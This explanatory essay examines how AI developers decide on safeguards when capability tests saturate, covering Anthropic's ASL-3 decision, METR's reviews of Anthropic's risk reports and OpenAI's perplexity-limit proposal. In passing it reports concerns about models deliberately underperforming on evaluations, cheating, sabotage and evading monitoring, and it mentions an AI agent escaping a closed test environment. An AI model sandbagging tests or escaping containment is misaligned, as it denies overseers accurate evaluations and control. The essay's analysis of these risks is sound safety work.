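Tests also leave out parts of the real task. If a project has 20 steps and a model has a 95 percent chance of giving correct help on each, about 36 percent of attempts (0.95²⁰) would be free of errors. Some errors are easy to fix, so the share of attempts that succeed could be much higher, but a test of single steps doesn't measure how often people recover from errors.

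Even a failed test is informative only if the model was trying to pass. METR warns that capable models may deliberately underperform on evaluations, and it has improved the automated monitors it uses to detect this and cheating.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links safeguards to capability thresholds. Until May 2025, every Claude model had the baseline protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). These include training the model to refuse dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) requests and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse for CBRN weapons, and security meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

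Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and wrote in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether the model's capabilities required those protections. Its policy requires the higher level if a model reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. A developer working under this rule must add safeguards unless it has evidence that the model is safe without them.

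Anthropic was able to conclude that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections. But it expected that models in the near future might, and it began preparing the protections, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They were ready by the time Opus 4 was. The wording of Anthropic's policy left it little choice but to use them unless it could first show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, though the company presents the decision to use them as a voluntary step that the policy allowed.

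The same system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) covers Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-2. Anthropic also ruled out the need for protections beyond ASL-3 for Opus 4. So in 2025 its assessments could still distinguish between models and between adjacent safety levels.

### Surveys, trends and trials with people

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to rule out ASL-4 for earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said it could not.

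Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated by August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from such research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, the commentary found. Other developers' models have also saturated tests for other dangers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, got full marks on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench.

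A staff survey has no built-in ceiling, because researchers can compare a model with any job they know. However, nobody has calibrated the researchers' answers against an outcome, and the researchers work for the company whose product they are judging. The yes-or-no form also hides progress. If a model takes over 80 percent of a researcher's work and does it in almost no time, the researcher can get through five times as much, but the answer to whether the model could fully replace the researcher would still be no.

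Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, objects more generally to relying on this kind of judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the industry can't develop safety standards if outsiders must trust opaque opinions. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that models may have learned during training to do well on existing tests.

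Developers can also watch for changes in the speed of progress, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. With Claude Mythos Preview included, estimated growth rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4, if it changed at Opus 4.6. The estimates differ because the later break leaves only about two months of progress to measure. Developers can use a trend like this as a warning of faster progress, but not to determine whether a model has a particular ability.

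Trials with people come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone carry out an attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes one design in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The result is the difference between the two groups' success rates. A model that answers every written question correctly may still add little in such a trial.

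Such trials take months, and small ones rule out very little. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it. The gain is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −7 to 27 points. A developer could truthfully report no significant effect, although the data are compatible with the model more than doubling the success rate.

Another problem in METR's trials of how much AI speeds up software developers was that some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose AI would save 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 percent of the time on five tasks, an average of 40 percent. If a developer withholds the last two, the study finds an average of only 20 percent. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its raw data suggested, and now considers this method unreliable.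 Missing tasks are worse for an analyst than off-scale readings, which at least show that the value was large.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Arguments that AI models pose little risk have long depended on the models' limited capabilities. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do great harm.

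A year later, Anthropic raised its rating for harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

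Tests that models already pass can't support a safety argument based on limited capabilities. Such an argument also has to be made again for each release, whereas safeguards that keep one model from doing harm may also work on a somewhat stronger one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on limited capabilities. It first argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it lists as a limitation the possibility that those capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes.

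METR's conclusion could still be correct. In late 2026, models still failed open-ended tasks such as designing useful evaluations, which is evidence of limits. But there are few such tasks, people have to grade them by judgement, and a model that is poor at planning research could still be good at concealing what it does.

The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They say, however, that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

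METR had extensive non-public data for a second review, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Even with far better access, METR could not say whether they had. The two findings are compatible because a developer sets an early warning threshold well below the level at which it expects a catastrophe.

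### OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

Saturated tests would matter less if developers had a measure of capability that did not depend on test questions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on November 22. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the tokens that actually came next had been given probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

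loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = exp(loss).

Pachocki published the loss, or log-perplexity, of OpenAI's own models. Lower loss means better prediction, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to emerge at losses below 0.8.

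He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it.

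Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. The next table shows how much capability can change without a change in the loss. The capability scores are Anthropic's, as reported in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

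| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was the more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If laboratories had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's loss, most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 could still have gone ahead.

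A limit might still slow development. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. At that rate, a year's progress would take 1.9 years under a limit. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models, especially if developers respond to a limit by putting all their effort into the other stages of training.

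Kaplan expects that push and counts it as another drawback. He considers reinforcement learning the riskier route because a model can learn unintended behaviour from a badly designed training environment. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

His remaining objection is that developers could easily game the number. They usually want a high benchmark score, but under a limit they would want their model to look worse than it is. Changes to training could raise the loss without making the finished model weaker.

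Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 225. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the other divides it into 225 tokens and has a loss of 1.00 per token. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this problem, but the models would also have to be tested on the same text. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not be corrected for this change.

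Kaplan proposes tracking three further things that loss doesn't measure: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking them raises the original problem again, because evaluators would need tests of each that the best models can't already pass.

### The floor under perplexity

Perplexity has a limit of its own, at the bottom of the scale. No model can predict everything in a text. If one token in ten is a random digit and a model predicts all the others perfectly, its average loss is still ln(10)/10, or 0.23. For any body of text,

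loss = entropy + the model's excess loss,

where the entropy is the part that no model could predict. As the excess shrinks, the loss levels off just above the entropy, however much the model improves in other ways.

Evaluators can estimate a benchmark's ceiling, but nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text. The fall from 0.91 to 0.80 on OpenAI's scale removed about 27 percent of the excess over that entropy if it is 0.5, and 52 percent if it is 0.7. An analyst who saw the curve flatten could not easily tell whether pretraining had slowed or the models were already close to that entropy.

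Loss is an average over all tokens, so it can also hide an important improvement even when it is well above the floor. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and a model raises the probability it gives to the correct token in those cases from 10 to 90 percent. The average loss falls by ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002, which is about 2 percent of the drop from 0.91 to 0.80. Detecting a change this small takes a lot of unseen text, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount.

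The floor does not seem to be the main problem for now, because the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen considerably since GPT-5.3 and is lower still for its next internal model. The effect of reinforcement learning on capability is a more serious reason not to use perplexity alone, because it makes a perplexity limit unreliable long before any model approaches the floor.

### Whether to act as if a threshold were crossed

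When tests can't rule a danger out, a developer can assume that it is present. Whether this is sensible depends on what the assumption costs. If safeguards cost K and prevent a share r of a harm H, they are worth having when the probability of danger p satisfies

p > K / (rH).

Suppose the harm is 1,000 units, and safeguards that prevent half of it impose a burden of 5. The safeguards are justified if the probability exceeds 1 percent, so a pass in any row of the first table is reason enough to add them. If the precaution is instead a pause that imposes a burden of 100 and also prevents half the harm, the probability has to exceed 20 percent. Only a pass in the top row, where the test has not yet saturated, gives a probability that high. A saturated test can therefore justify precautions with a small burden, but a developer needs other evidence to justify one with a large burden.

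The ASL-3 protections were a fairly small burden by this standard. Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests. Even if filters blocked only one legitimate request in a thousand, they would block a million in every billion. Pausing is a much larger burden. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and said that this had "a real competitive cost". A developer that pauses alone also gives less cautious competitors time to catch up, which is OpenAI's main argument for shared rules.

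Safeguards may also protect less than the developer thinks. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. It then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. In the formula, r had been smaller than Anthropic believed, so the same precaution was worth less.

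Removing a precaution is harder than adding one. In 2025 Anthropic said it might lift the ASL-3 protections on Opus 4 if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold for them. A saturated test can't support that conclusion, so safeguards added because of uncertainty are likely to stay. Japan's tsunami warnings are easier to correct because the agency that issues them assumes the largest earthquake only until it has a better magnitude estimate, which it expects about 15 minutes later.

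A cautious developer also needs to have stronger safeguards ready. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution because it had started building the protections before any model clearly needed them. If a developer can't rule out that a model needs a higher level of protection, and the safeguards for that level don't exist yet, it has to delay the model or release it with weaker protection. Developers could avoid that choice by preparing each level before models saturate the tests for it, but they would have to pay for safeguards they may never need.
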